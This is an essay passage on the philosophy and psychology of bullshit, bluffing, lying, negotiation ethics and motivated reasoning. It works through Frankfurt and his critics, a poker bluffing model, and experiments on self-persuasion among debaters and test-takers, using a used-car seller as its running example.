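Bullshitters can pay close attention to some facts while ignoring whether what they say is true. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, imagines Edwina, an advertiser who helps make a television commercial for a weight-loss pill. Nobody has shown that the pill is safe or effective, and Edwina has never wondered whether it is. But she has tirelessly studied which words and pictures will make viewers trust it, and she may also be an authority on baseball or German Romantic poetry. Reitsma calls her indifference to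 the truth "local" because it is limited to particular questions, whereas Frankfurt's argument depends on bullshitters being indifferent to the truth globally.

This makes it harder to accept that bullshitting weakens a person's grip on facts in general. Frankfurt offers no evidence for this, and Reitsma finds it far-fetched. A bullshitter who lost touch with reality would soon misjudge her audience, so Edwina needs to keep track of the facts to do her job. Reitsma concedes that some people bullshit so constantly that they seem out of practice at working out what is true. Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang also gave Frankfurt's claim a little support in 2021, when they reported that people who bullshit more often are more receptive to several kinds of misleading information. But the same correlation would appear if some people were already careless about both what they say and what they accept.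 To find out whether bullshitting itself weakens judgement, somebody would have to follow new salespeople for several years and test their judgement of the things they sell and of things they don't.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to believe. A seller who never opens a service book will probably get worse at reading them, even if his judgement of other things is unaffected.

Even if bullshitting did dull the mind, it wouldn't follow that it does more harm than lying. As Reitsma points out, the first person to suffer would be the bullshitter. His listeners may be no worse off than a liar's. Suppose that fifty out of a hundred cars have new gearboxes and that buyers believe whatever they hear. A seller who says that every gearbox is new, without caring whether it's true, leaves fifty buyers with a false belief. So does a seller who reads all the service books before telling buyers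 the same thing, knowing it is false for fifty of the cars.

A liar's knowledge of the truth can make matters better or worse. If he found that the brakes were failing on a car a family wanted to buy, he might hold back, and a court could later make him say what he knew. But he can also get rid of the service books that would expose him, or send the buyers of the fifty bad cars to a mechanic who owes him a favour. An indifferent seller wouldn't know which buyers to send. Reitsma adds that the same people often both lie and speak without caring what is true. If somebody asked Edwina directly whether she had checked that the pill was safe, she would probably notice that she hadn't, and she might then lie. It would be very hard to tell afterwards which of her statements had done the damage.

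Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, agrees that bullshit threatens truth but thinks the danger comes from its effect on listeners. In his view, bullshit always seems more interesting than it is, and often more comforting. Looking closely spoils the pleasure, so listeners have a reason not to inquire and to resent anyone who does. He also doubts that indifference to truth explains why bullshit is so common. Professors who care deeply about truth still write inflated letters of reference, because their students would otherwise lose out to students with inflated letters. Cova's evidence for the possible effect on listeners is indirect. He cites studies in which people who found randomly generated statements profound also said the statements moved them, and he infers that such people would rather not look into what the statements mean.

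Part of Frankfurt's argument still holds when applied to organisations instead of individual minds. If the salesmen at a car dealership lie about faults, somebody has to know what the faults are. But if they are all indifferent to the truth, the service books may go unread for years, and nobody will be able to tell the owner which cars are dangerous if he later decides to be honest.

### Honest nonsense and careful evasions

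Frankfurt's definition depends on the speaker's state of mind, and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that this left out an important kind of bullshit. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, he discusses academic writing that cannot be made clear, because any clear version would no longer be recognisable as what the author said. Honest people can produce it. Cohen gives as an example a sentence about dialectic and class struggle by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, which sounds good if read quickly, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. A student who believes such a sentence and repeats it is sincere but still talking nonsense. Cohen offers a test, which he credits to Arthur Brown, that counts a sentence as unclear if adding or removing "not" makes no difference to how plausible it seems.

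Cohen didn't think he had refuted Frankfurt. He concluded that Frankfurt was interested in a way of speaking, while he was interested in a fault in the resulting text. Prospect's *It’s all bullshit* (2025) summarises Frankfurt's reply, which complained that Cohen had declined to define "clear" and asked how unclear a text must be before it counts. A text may also seem obscure because it is original, and scholars may make sense of it later. These are fair questions, but Cohen also had a good reason for looking at the text. Readers can inspect it, whereas they can only guess at the writer's motives, and a wrong guess may lead them to accuse an honest person of not caring about truth.

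Cohen's test wouldn't catch the indifferent seller. "The gearbox is not new" means something different from "The gearbox is new", and the buyer would react to it very differently. The seller's claim is clear, but the problem is that he would make it about any car.

Carson objects that some bullshitters take great care over the truth. In an example that Cova quotes, a journalist asks a politician whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that established a right to abortion in the United States. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose the votes of people who support that right, so she replies that many factors matter, that the Court is a venerable institution and that it needs people of outstanding intellect. She is anxious not to say anything false on television, yet she is plainly bullshitting.

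In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (2025), Stokke and Fallis restate an answer they first gave in 2017. They think of conversation as a shared inquiry made up of smaller questions, such as when the bus leaves. On their 2017 definition, a person bullshits about a question if she offers an answer to it without caring whether her evidence suggests that the answer is true or false. The politician cares whether each of her sentences is true, but she isn't interested in settling the question about her nominees. The definition keeps Frankfurt's idea of indifference but applies it to the question instead of the sentence.

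Cova replies with a restaurant menu that offers a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", meaning fish and potatoes. The menu's writer took care to answer correctly the question of what there is to eat, but most people would still call the description bullshit. Cova also thinks the 2017 definition is too broad. He imagines Bob, whose illness gives him very good days and very bad ones, and who is so tired of people asking how he is that he always says "fine" without thinking. Bob is bullshitting under this definition, which seems harsh.

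One could defend the definition by saying that "fine" is usually a greeting and not an answer, although Bob's friends really do want to know. The menu is a harder case for the definition. Cova's own definition counts a claim as bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution but a minimally competent person would see on closer inspection that the contribution is much less interesting. That covers the menu and Cohen's obscure texts, but it groups together speakers whom a listener should treat quite differently. The diner can work out that she will get fish, because the menu's writer would have used other words for venison. The voter learns nothing from the politician's remarks about the venerable Court, because the politician could have made the same remarks if she supported abortion rights and wanted to hide that instead.

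Quassim Cassam focuses on an attitude behind the statement, which he calls epistemic insouciance, a casual lack of concern about whether one's beliefs have any basis in reality or good evidence. He regards bullshit as its main product, but people can have this attitude without being bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense. For example, a car dealer might believe whatever he last heard in the pub about a make of car and repeat it in good faith. He isn't a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense because he hides nothing about what he is doing, but his customers learn no more from him than from one. Edwina is an awkward case for Cassam because she is not at all casual in how she works. He could answer that a person's attitude may vary by topic, and that she is casual about the one thing her viewers need to know.

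### When a lie is also bullshit

Frankfurt at first set bullshit apart from lying, but by 2002 he accepted that a person can do both at once. Advertisers, he wrote, generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so what they say is bullshit. But they may also know that it is false, in which case they are lying as well. Carson later used counterexamples to make the same point against the original essay. Stokke and Fallis illustrate the overlap by extending the story of the Fourth of July orator. She tells her audience that George Washington chopped down a cherry tree, although she has researched his life and is sure that he didn't. She is lying because she asserts something she believes is false, but she says it only to look patriotic.

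Stokke and Fallis compare two lies. Jerry doesn't want to go to Ben's house for dinner, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella and knows he is going to Chicago, so she tells him it always rains there at that time of year. Both believe what they say is false, and both want their listener to believe it. Yet many people feel that Louise is bullshitting and Jerry isn't.

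Some philosophers think this feeling is a mistake. One could say that both are bullshitting, since neither cares about falsehood for its own sake and each is after something else. Jerry may seem different only because his motive is kinder. But then nearly every lie becomes bullshit, except those told for fun. In 2017 Stokke and Fallis took the view that neither is bullshitting, because Louise does want to settle the question of Chicago's weather in a particular way. Kenny Easwaran's 2025 definition has the same result. It says that people bullshit either when their main goal isn't to be believed on trust, or when it is but they have no opinion about whether what they say is true. Louise meets neither condition, since she wants Tom to trust her and does have an opinion.

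In their 2025 paper Stokke and Fallis explore a way to keep the difference between Jerry and Louise. They say that a speaker fails to be guided by the truth if two things hold:

- if she believed the statement to be true, she would make it for certain reasons;
- if she believed it to be false, she would make it for the same reasons.

Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella, whatever she thought about Chicago's weather. But if Jerry really were having dinner with his mother, he would say so because it was true. His reason for telling the truth would differ from his reason for lying, so he is lying without bullshitting.

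One objection is that Louise, too, would mention the rain because it was true, if she thought it was. Stokke and Fallis reply that even then Tom could fairly complain that she was "just saying" it to sell an umbrella, whereas the same complaint from Ben would sound strange if Jerry really had plans with his mother. This is persuasive as long as Jerry is as they describe him, but they acknowledge that if his overriding aim were to avoid dinner at Ben's, he would arguably be bullshitting as well.

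Frankfurt and his critics want to know what is wrong with the speaker, so their test concerns the speaker's reasons. Those reasons matter much less to a listener trying to work out what to believe, who has to go by the words. Suppose Jerry never wants to go to Ben's and always says that he is busy, sometimes because he is and sometimes because he would rather watch television. Ben hears the same thing every time, so he can't learn from it whether Jerry has plans.

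### Where bullshit and speech optimised to be believed part

The indifferent seller belongs in both categories, since he chooses his claim for what he will gain if the buyer believes it and hides from her that he has no idea whether it is true. So does Louise, if she would have talked about rain in Chicago whatever she believed about it. A speaker who knows that a claim is false can still belong in both, provided that the knowledge doesn't affect what he says. The seller who knows where the rust is and leads the buyer round the other side of the car belongs in neither, because he uses his knowledge of the rust to decide where to take her.

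The Fourth of July orator is a bullshitter, but his remarks about the Founding Fathers aren't optimised to be believed. He needs his audience to believe that he is a patriot, and if they did, even historians who thought he was wrong about the Founders would applaud him. Much evasive talk is similar. The politician who calls the Supreme Court venerable needs the journalist to move on to another question. She doesn't need to convince voters that the Court is venerable, which most of them probably think already.

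Some speech optimised to be believed isn't bullshit by Frankfurt's definition, because he requires the speaker to misrepresent what he is up to. A seller who has slipped into saying whatever persuades buyers, without noticing it, may not be hiding anything. The toothpaste company's slogan may not involve any pretence either, if the copywriter was sincere and the manager who chose it based on sales figures assumed that somebody else had asked the dentists.

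## How it differs from bluffing

People use the word "bluff" for two different things. A poker player bluffs when she bets on a weak hand, hoping her opponent will fold. A student bluffs his way through an oral exam when he hasn't read the novel and talks as if he had. Both present a weak position as a strong one, but the poker player knows how weak her hand is, while the student's weakness is that he doesn't know the subject.

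Bluffing doesn't require words. Lit Hub's *The Natural World Can Teach Us a Lot About the Ancient Art* describes how mantis shrimp do it. Normally, a big shrimp waves its claws at an intruder and a small one flees. A moulting shrimp can't punch, but leaving its hole would be more dangerous than risking a fight, so shrimp of every size wave their claws while moulting. Intruders know how hard a healthy shrimp can hit, so they are reluctant to test whether this one can.

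### Which kind Frankfurt had in mind

Frankfurt says that bullshit is closer to bluffing than to lying. He draws on the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives one meaning of the verb "bullshit" as bluffing one's way through something by talking nonsense, as the student does. He argues that lying is mainly a matter of falsity and bluffing a matter of fakery, and that bullshit, like bluffing, is fake but need not be false.

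He is right about the student. A student who correctly guesses that the novel ends with a wedding is still faking, because he is pretending to have read it. The argument doesn't apply to poker, where betting on a strong hand isn't a bluff. A poker player looks at her cards and then decides whether to misrepresent them, so she is more like Frankfurt's liar, who starts from what he takes to be the truth.

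Horn writes in *Practice to deceive* that philosophers, lawyers and writers on business ethics all recognise that bluffing matters but disagree about what it is and how it relates to lying. Some of the disagreement may come from using one word for both activities. Horn suggests that a bluff, unlike other deceptions, can always be called, and fails when it is.

Unlike the indifferent car seller, even the student has a reason to try to be right. His examiner knows how the novel ends, so his best chance is to give the ending he thinks most likely, and he fakes only his confidence. The seller's buyer can't check what he tells her, so he needs a story she will find likely, whatever he thinks of it himself.

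### What a bet reveals

A simple version of poker shows how much a bluffer can give away. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses a model in which two players each put in, say, $50, for a pot of $100. One of them draws a card that only she sees. Suppose both players know that the card is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser. She can check, which means she bets nothing and the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet another $100. If she bets, her opponent can fold and let her have the pot, or he can call by putting in $100 too, in which case the better hand takes everything.

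She should always bet a winning card, because she can't do worse than by checking. How often she should bet a losing one is less obvious. These are her average winnings per hand, after subtracting her first $50:

| What she does | If he always folds to a bet | If he always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bets only strong hands | $0 | $50 |
| Bets strong hands and half the weak ones | $25 | $25 |
| Bets every hand | $50 | $0 |

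If she never bluffs, he will learn to fold whenever she bets, and she will only break even. If she bets every hand, he will learn to call, and she will break even again. Bluffing on half her weak hands earns her $25 whatever he does.

She should bluff just often enough that calling and folding are equally good for him. When he calls, he loses $100 if she is strong and wins $200 if she is bluffing, so calling breaks even when a third of her bets are bluffs. Half of her hands are strong, so for a third of her bets to be bluffs, she must bluff with a quarter of all her hands, which is half of the weak ones. He should call half the time, because then a bluff wins $100 as often as it loses $100, and she can't profit by bluffing more.

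Before she bets, he thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she is strong. She bets all her strong hands and half her weak ones, so she is twice as likely to bet with a strong hand as with a weak one, and after a bet he should put the chance at 2/3. If she checks, he knows she is weak. But if she bet every hand without looking at her cards, her bet would leave the chance at 1/2. Once he caught on he would call every time, so looking at her cards is worth $25 a hand to her.

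The bet can be much stronger evidence than this. Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) considers a player with a 25% chance of holding the winning hand who can bet as much as the pot. She should bluff on one weak hand in six, and her bet then raises the chance that she has the winning hand from 25% to the same 2/3.

But a bet can be uninformative even when the player has looked at her cards. If at least two thirds of her hands were strong, then under Ferguson and Ferguson's solution she would bet every time and her opponent would fold every time. She would know when she was bluffing, but he would learn nothing from the bet, because she would no longer have any reason to hold back with a weak hand.

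### Bluffs that everyone expects

The poker player could tell her opponent how often she bluffs and lose nothing, because knowing this wouldn't let him hold her below $25, but the indifferent seller could never tell the buyer that he says the same thing about every car.

A bluff can deceive people even when they expect bluffing. Sobel counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. When a player bets on a weak hand, her opponent becomes more confident that it is strong, whereas a check would have revealed that it was weak. The bet deceives him even though his beliefs about her bets are correct on average.

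Albert Carr made the best-known case for expected bluffing in the Harvard Business Review in 1968. He compared business to poker and argued that it has its own rules, set by law, so managers' only moral duty is to obey the law. According to a university teaching outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, he based this on the factual claims that typical business practices break the rules of ordinary morality, that most businesspeople accept those practices anyway, and that anyone who refuses to take part is at a serious disadvantage.

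Some evidence suggests that people judge bluffing in negotiations leniently. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* cites a British survey about six kinds of lie. Respondents thought that misstating one's finances while haggling over a new car was less wrong than any of the others except lying about one's age to buy beer. American lawyers' professional rules also make an exception for statements about price and what settlement a client would accept.

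Sherwood thinks Carr's defence depends on everyone at the table having tacitly agreed that they may lie and be lied to, and he doesn't believe they have. He imagines a salesman, Zach, who falsely tells a customer that other firms are interested in a packaging machine and that his boss won't allow a discount. If the customer had agreed to be lied to, Zach should be able to add that these claims may or may not be true without changing anything. But then the customer would have no reason to listen to them. Zach makes the claims because he hopes the customer will believe them. Sidgwick had already discussed an older version of this argument in *Methods of Ethics*, that lies would become useless if everybody thought them justified.

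Poker shows that the argument goes too far. Everyone at a poker table accepts bluffing, yet bets still carry information, because a bluff costs $100 when somebody calls it. Zach loses nothing by mentioning other customers, so he can do it with everyone. That makes his remarks worthless, whether or not anyone has agreed to allow bluffing.

Sobel adds that lies can still convey information if listeners fully anticipate them. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), Thomas Carson gives the example of a homeowner who says she won't take less than $90,000 when she would accept $80,000. If every seller added exactly $10,000 and every buyer knew it, buyers would subtract it. Such a custom would be hard to maintain, since any one seller could gain by adding $15,000.

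Courts have had to decide how far buyers should be expected to discount a seller's claims. In *Vulcan Metals Co. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918), the buyer of a vacuum-cleaner business complained that the seller had exaggerated what the machine could do. Judge Learned Hand excused the general praise because the buyer had had every chance to test the machine, and because neither side in such a deal usually believes the seller's opinions of his own goods. He thought sellers talk this way mainly because they would arouse suspicion if they didn't. A buyer learns almost nothing from praise that every seller gives.

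Hand did not extend this to the seller's alleged claim that the machines had never been on the market. He sent that claim back for a jury to consider because it was a statement of fact that might have decided the purchase. He also said that a seller has no excuse for giving a false opinion when the buyer may reasonably rely on it, as when a chemist describes a compound to a layman.

Other critics attack the comparison with poker itself. *Of Dice and Men* criticises Carr for moving between poker and games in general, although only some games involve bluffing. Sherwood points out that a poker game mostly affects its players, while patients may pay more for their medicines if Zach overcharges for the packaging machine. He also argues that expecting something is different from consenting to it, and borrows Gil Hersch's example of someone whose commute requires him to live in a high-crime neighbourhood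 but who has not thereby agreed to be mugged.

In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) accepts that negotiators don't generally consent to lies but still defends lying about one's price limit. His example is Puritanical Paolo, who disapproves of bluffing. Paolo tells a table of poker players that he doesn't consent to it, then sits down to play anyway. Strudler thinks they may bluff him, because he knowingly and voluntarily took the risk and it would be unfair to make them change their game for him. Strudler would not excuse a seller who lied about the goods.

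The Paolo example is convincing, but Paolo didn't need to play poker, while a car buyer may need a car to get to work. People may also lie about more than prices. Sherwood describes an experiment in which 96 business students played a truck manufacturer and knew that a part they were ordering would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 55% lied, 43% concealed the truth and 2% told it.

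Strudler also thinks that lies about price limits can help people reach a deal. A taxi driver in Madrid once told him that his ten boxes were far too many to carry, apparently to open bargaining for a higher fare. Strudler believed him and rented a car. He uses the story to show that a lie can signal a high price, but the signal failed because he didn't know they were bargaining.

### When one side doesn't know the rules

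Carson gives the example of a naive adolescent buying a used car, who hasn't agreed to be lied to and may not know that sellers lie. Strudler accepts that his defence fails for such a buyer, who can't knowingly take a risk he has never heard of. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson argues that misstating one's limit usually isn't a lie, because nobody takes a negotiator to be vouching for such statements. He still thinks it is usually wrong unless one has good reason to believe the other side is doing it too, and the adolescent gives the seller no such reason. *The Moral Poker Face* objects more broadly that, unlike poker players, people in everyday situations don't know that bluffing is part of the game.

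Ferguson and Ferguson mention that theorists call a game a "pseudo-game" if one of the players doesn't know all its rules. Suppose the poker player's opponent has never heard of bluffing, so he takes every bet as proof of a strong hand and folds. Her best reply is to bet every hand, which earns her $50 instead of $25, and she no longer has any reason to look at her cards. His ignorance turns her from a bluffer who responds to the facts into something like the indifferent seller. He may take a long time to find out because he doesn't see her cards when he folds, although he might eventually notice that she never checks.

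A used-car seller has the same incentive with an adolescent buyer. An experienced buyer who is told the gearbox is new will ask for the paperwork, so the seller has to know what it says. He doesn't need to check the service book if the buyer believes whatever he hears.

### Asking for particulars

A poker player calls a bluff by paying to see the cards, and a listener can test someone who is bluffing his way through a subject by asking for details. Frankfurt discusses lines from Ezra Pound's *Canto LXXIV* in which one man asks another what the books of the Bible are and adds, "Name 'em, don't bullshit ME." Frankfurt takes the speaker to suspect that the other man's claim to know the Bible, or to care about it, is empty talk. The question is a good test because only someone who knows the Bible can answer it easily, and anyone can check the answer at the front of a copy.

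The car buyer can likewise ask which garage replaced the gearbox. The answer is of little use unless she can check it, since the seller can invent a garage that has closed. Suppose 90% of sellers who had read about a replacement could name a garage that confirmed it when she rang, and 5% of those who hadn't could do so by luck. A confirmed answer would then be 18 times as likely from a seller who had read about a replacement as from one who hadn't. If she had thought the chances were even before asking, she could now be about 95% sure that the seller had read about it.

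She could also ask about something that doesn't exist, as researchers do when they ask people how well they know invented concepts. If she asks whether the car's "Harlan valve" has been replaced and the seller says it has, she has learnt how he answers questions. The lying seller is harder to catch this way because he has read the service book. He can truthfully say who changed the oil and when, and that there is no Harlan valve. He only has to lie about the gearbox.

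## How it differs from motivated reasoning and self-deception

The seller who has persuaded himself is harder to catch than a bluffer because he isn't hiding anything. He wants the gearbox to be new and has come to believe that it is, so he is sincere when he tells the buyer it was replaced.

### A fault in the world model

Psychologists call the process that convinced him motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda (1990) uses "motivation" to mean any wish about how a piece of reasoning turns out. People who want to be accurate use the facts and methods they think most suitable, while people who want a particular answer use the ones most likely to produce it.

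Kunda argues that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and may work out a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that her search was one-sided, or that she might have made a case for the opposite if she had wanted to. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. The seller may likewise remember that the car changed gear smoothly and had a careful last owner, but forget the whine.

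The indifferent seller may have accurate beliefs, but he speaks without considering them. The self-persuaded seller says what he believes, but his wishes have already altered his beliefs.

If they had to rely on the gearbox themselves, the self-persuaded seller would drive the car across the Alps, while the indifferent seller would look underneath it first. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reviews some research on people in this position. In a laboratory experiment by Chen and Gesche with 99 participants, advisers who earned a commission for recommending one investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Real financial advisers also put their own money into poorly performing funds that pay them commission. They may have believed in those funds before selling them, but prior belief is less likely to explain the laboratory result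 because the experimenters decided who got the commission.

Penalties for false claims work less well on someone who has convinced himself that his claim is true. In the gearbox example, a true claim was worth $400 to the seller and a false one lost him $80. Looking in the service book was worth $40 to the indifferent seller, who thought the claim equally likely to be true or false. A seller who is 95% sure that the gearbox is new expects $376 if he makes the claim without checking (0.95 × $400 − 0.05 × $80) and $380 if he checks first. Checking is worth only $4 to him, so he is unlikely to spend an afternoon on it, even if he sincerely wants to avoid a refund.

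Warnings may also come too late. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people were less biased if they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments. People who found out after seeing the evidence, but before giving their judgment, were as biased as those who didn't expect to justify theirs.

### A conclusion written first

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) uses a parable to explain what is wrong with reasoning towards a chosen answer. An auctioneer has two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the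 space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest.

Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and the boxes' owners bid for an arguer who will claim that the winner's box holds it. The arguer writes that conclusion first, and nothing he adds above it can make it more likely to be true. Box B holds the diamond in some fixed share of the auctions its owner wins, whatever the arguer writes. If the owners can't read the signs on the boxes, his conclusion shows only who had more money to spend. A curious inquirer writes down the signs on both boxes first and then works out that box B has, say, an 85% chance of holding the diamond. Different signs would have led her to a different number, so her conclusion is evidence about the boxes.

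Yudkowsky means this mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. A driver who doesn't want to pay for new brakes may look for reasons why his squealing ones don't need replacing. Whether he crashes depends on the rule that determined his conclusion, "Never repair anything expensive", and not on how good his reasons sound.

Kunda's reasoner isn't quite like the clever arguer, because she gives up her preferred conclusion if she can't find a respectable case for it. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people often start with a tentative conclusion and then adjust it. Someone who would have answered 45 without bias might start from 65 and end at 55. Her answer is wrong, but it still depends partly on the evidence.

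More evidence can make a motivated reasoner's sincere opinion less informative, because it gives him more chances to find support for what he wants to believe. Suppose a seller can look at nine clues about whether a gearbox is new or old, such as its noise and the state of its bolts, and each one independently points the right way 70% of the time. If he goes with the majority, he is right about 90% of the time, and more clues would make him more reliable. Now suppose he wants the gearbox to be new and needs only one favourable clue to convince himself. He will find one almost every time if it is new, but also 96% of the time if it is old. A buyer who initially gave the gearbox a 50% chance of being new should therefore raise her estimate only to 51% on hearing his sincere opinion. With three clues, he would convince himself 97% of the time if the gearbox was new and 66% of the time if it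 was old, so she could raise her estimate to 60%.

Yudkowsky also warns against using the parable to dismiss other people. Anyone can accuse an opponent of starting from his conclusion, and may do so only to protect their own. An opponent who did start from his conclusion can still be right, as a paid arguer probably is when he says it is daytime because the sun is shining.

### Two theories of why people convince themselves

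Believing false things usually harms the person who believes them, so self-deception needs an explanation. In an interview with Gareth Cook, *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, the biologist Robert Trivers recalls wondering in the 1970s why natural selection would produce such good organs of perception and then distort the information they provide. He first published his answer in 1976: people who deceive themselves are better at deceiving others. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops the theory. A conscious liar may give himself away by nervousness or by the effort of keeping his story straight. Self-deception removes these signs because the speaker believes what he says.

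Self-deception seems impossible if it works like deceiving someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* describes two paradoxes. The seller would have to believe both that the gearbox is old, as the deceiver, and that it isn't, as the person deceived. He would also have to carry out a plan to fool himself without his knowledge of the plan spoiling it. Von Hippel and Trivers avoid both problems by counting a failure to take in unwelcome information as self-deception. A seller who avoids opening the service book never has to believe that the gearbox is old, and he doesn't need a plan.

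Critics also object to the term "self-deception". Robert Kurzban argues that if the mind is made up of many specialised parts, there is hardly a "self" to deceive. The psychologist Hugo Mercier makes a similar complaint in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, and adds that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. Trivers agrees that the results can be disastrous, and partly blames self-deception for the Air Florida crash near Washington, in which the pilot explained away the danger signs that his co-pilot pointed out during take-off. But occasional disasters don't refute the theory, which requires only that self-deception benefited our ancestors on average.

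In a rival theory, Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber propose that people developed the ability to reason in order to persuade others. On this view, reasoning is good at producing arguments for one's own side, and self-persuasion is a by-product. A lawyer who spends a week looking for points in her client's favour finds many and comes to think his case is strong, though she might have argued it just as well without believing it.

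Mercier and Sperber's theory has to explain why she doesn't correct for the fact that, when making the list, she knowingly looked only for points on one side. People who corrected for this would have avoided harmful mistakes. Von Hippel and Trivers can explain it because, in their theory, the false belief itself brings a benefit. Mercier and Sperber could reply that people are bad at correcting for evidence they haven't looked for, which other experiments support. Kunda's evidence shows that people can reason carefully when they want to be accurate, but in many of her examples they became careful because they expected to justify themselves to somebody, so it doesn't clearly count against a theory based on persuasion.

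The theories make different predictions about whether believing a claim helps a speaker persuade others. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, a speaker who believes the claim should be more convincing than one who has the same arguments but doesn't believe it.

### Experiments on people with something to sell

For a long time, critics could explain away most evidence of motivated reasoning. In the 1970s, some psychologists pointed out that a person may draw a flattering conclusion because it fits what they already believed, not because they want it to be true. A student who usually does well and then fails an exam has some reason to suspect the exam. To rule out this explanation, experimenters have to control which conclusion each participant wants to reach.

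In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) studied 306 people online. Each wrote a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus that depended on how well it worked. The experimenters told some to make him likable, others to make him unlikable, and the rest to convey whatever impression they formed. The writers first watched short videos of Mark and could stop whenever they liked. Some saw him behave well at first, returning a wallet for instance, and then get worse until he punched a friend. Others saw the videos in the opposite order.

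People with a reason to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner if the pleasant videos came first. They ended up liking him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The results fit the theory that people convince themselves before they convince others. But writers who stopped after the pleasant videos had pleasant stories fresh in their minds, which could have improved their speeches whether or not they believed what they wrote.

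In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) measured what people believed separately from what they said to persuade others. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and divided them into groups of four. Half of the participants then learnt that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated the chance that they had done so, with a €3 prize for accuracy. Because two people in every four were in the top two, the true average was 50%. People who expected an interview put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the others at 57.8%. That difference was only just statistically significant by the usual test, but in a second experiment with 400 people the figures were 60.8% and 54.4%.

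Each participant next saw a coloured ball. It was black three times out of four for people in the top two, and one time out of four for everyone else. So luck alone made some people more confident than others of the same ability. In the interview, each participant said only one sentence, which gave their chance of being in the top two. For every extra percentage point of private confidence, the interviewers' estimates rose by about 0.3 points. Some of the gain came from naming a higher number, but more confident people also got higher estimates than others who named the same number. Participants weren't allowed to give arguments, so better arguments can't explain the gain.

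This is the best evidence that belief itself helps, but the benefit is small. If people who expect to persuade someone become four points more confident, the interviewer's estimate of them should rise by little more than one point. Most contestants gained in a more direct way, by claiming a higher figure than they privately believed. In the second experiment, some contestants heard about the interviews only after giving their private estimates, and they did no worse than those told beforehand. By the end of the interviews the two groups were about equally confident, perhaps because those told later became more confident as soon as they heard. That would fit the theory, but the whole sequence, from wanting to persuade to succeeding, has not been tested directly.

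Debating competitions offer a more natural setting, because organisers assign speakers to a side at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare arguments on subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union. Just before they spoke, they estimated how likely relevant factual claims were to be true, with prizes for accuracy. They also estimated the chance that their side would win in the other rooms, where their skill made no difference.

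On factual questions, debaters speaking for a motion gave answers about 7 percentage points more favourable to it than those speaking against it. They were also 6 points more confident that its supporters would win elsewhere. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary between people. Before the debate, the debaters' side made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, many of which used small samples.

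Hearing the other side for an hour hardly changed this. Debaters learnt new arguments against their position, but the gap on the facts only narrowed to 5 points, and much of it remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts but just as much about who would win. The judges predicted the effect quite well, so the debating community evidently knows about it.

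Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in several ways in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, and the main results held. But when they compared debaters' answers about facts from before and after the debaters learnt their side, speakers for a motion had moved 9 points towards it, while speakers against it hadn't clearly moved. The original study had compared debaters with judges, who had no side, and concluded that both groups of speakers had shifted. At the online tournaments, the averages were roughly 61 for supporters, 55 for judges and 52 for opponents. It may be easier to talk oneself into a proposal than out of one, but these results don't settle the question.

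These results do not strongly support either theory of self-persuasion. Debaters thought of about one more argument for their own side than for the other. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, this imbalance explained 44% of the debaters' extra confidence but only 14% of the shift in their beliefs about facts. The second figure is lower than one would expect if self-persuasion were simply a by-product of collecting arguments, but counting arguments is a crude measure of what people have been thinking about. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their position scored slightly higher with the judges, as von Hippel and Trivers would predict, but chance could easily have produced a difference that small.

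People's judgement of what is fair seems to depend a good deal on when they learn which side they are on. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of participants read the file of an invented court case and negotiated a settlement. Their ideas of a fair settlement were much further apart when they learnt their roles before reading the file than when they learnt them afterwards. The effect was 1.09 standard deviations, and Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner found 0.65 when they repeated the experiment in 2019. A dealer who wants to know the truth about a car should therefore have it inspected before deciding whether to sell it.

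### Does optimisation need a conscious intention?

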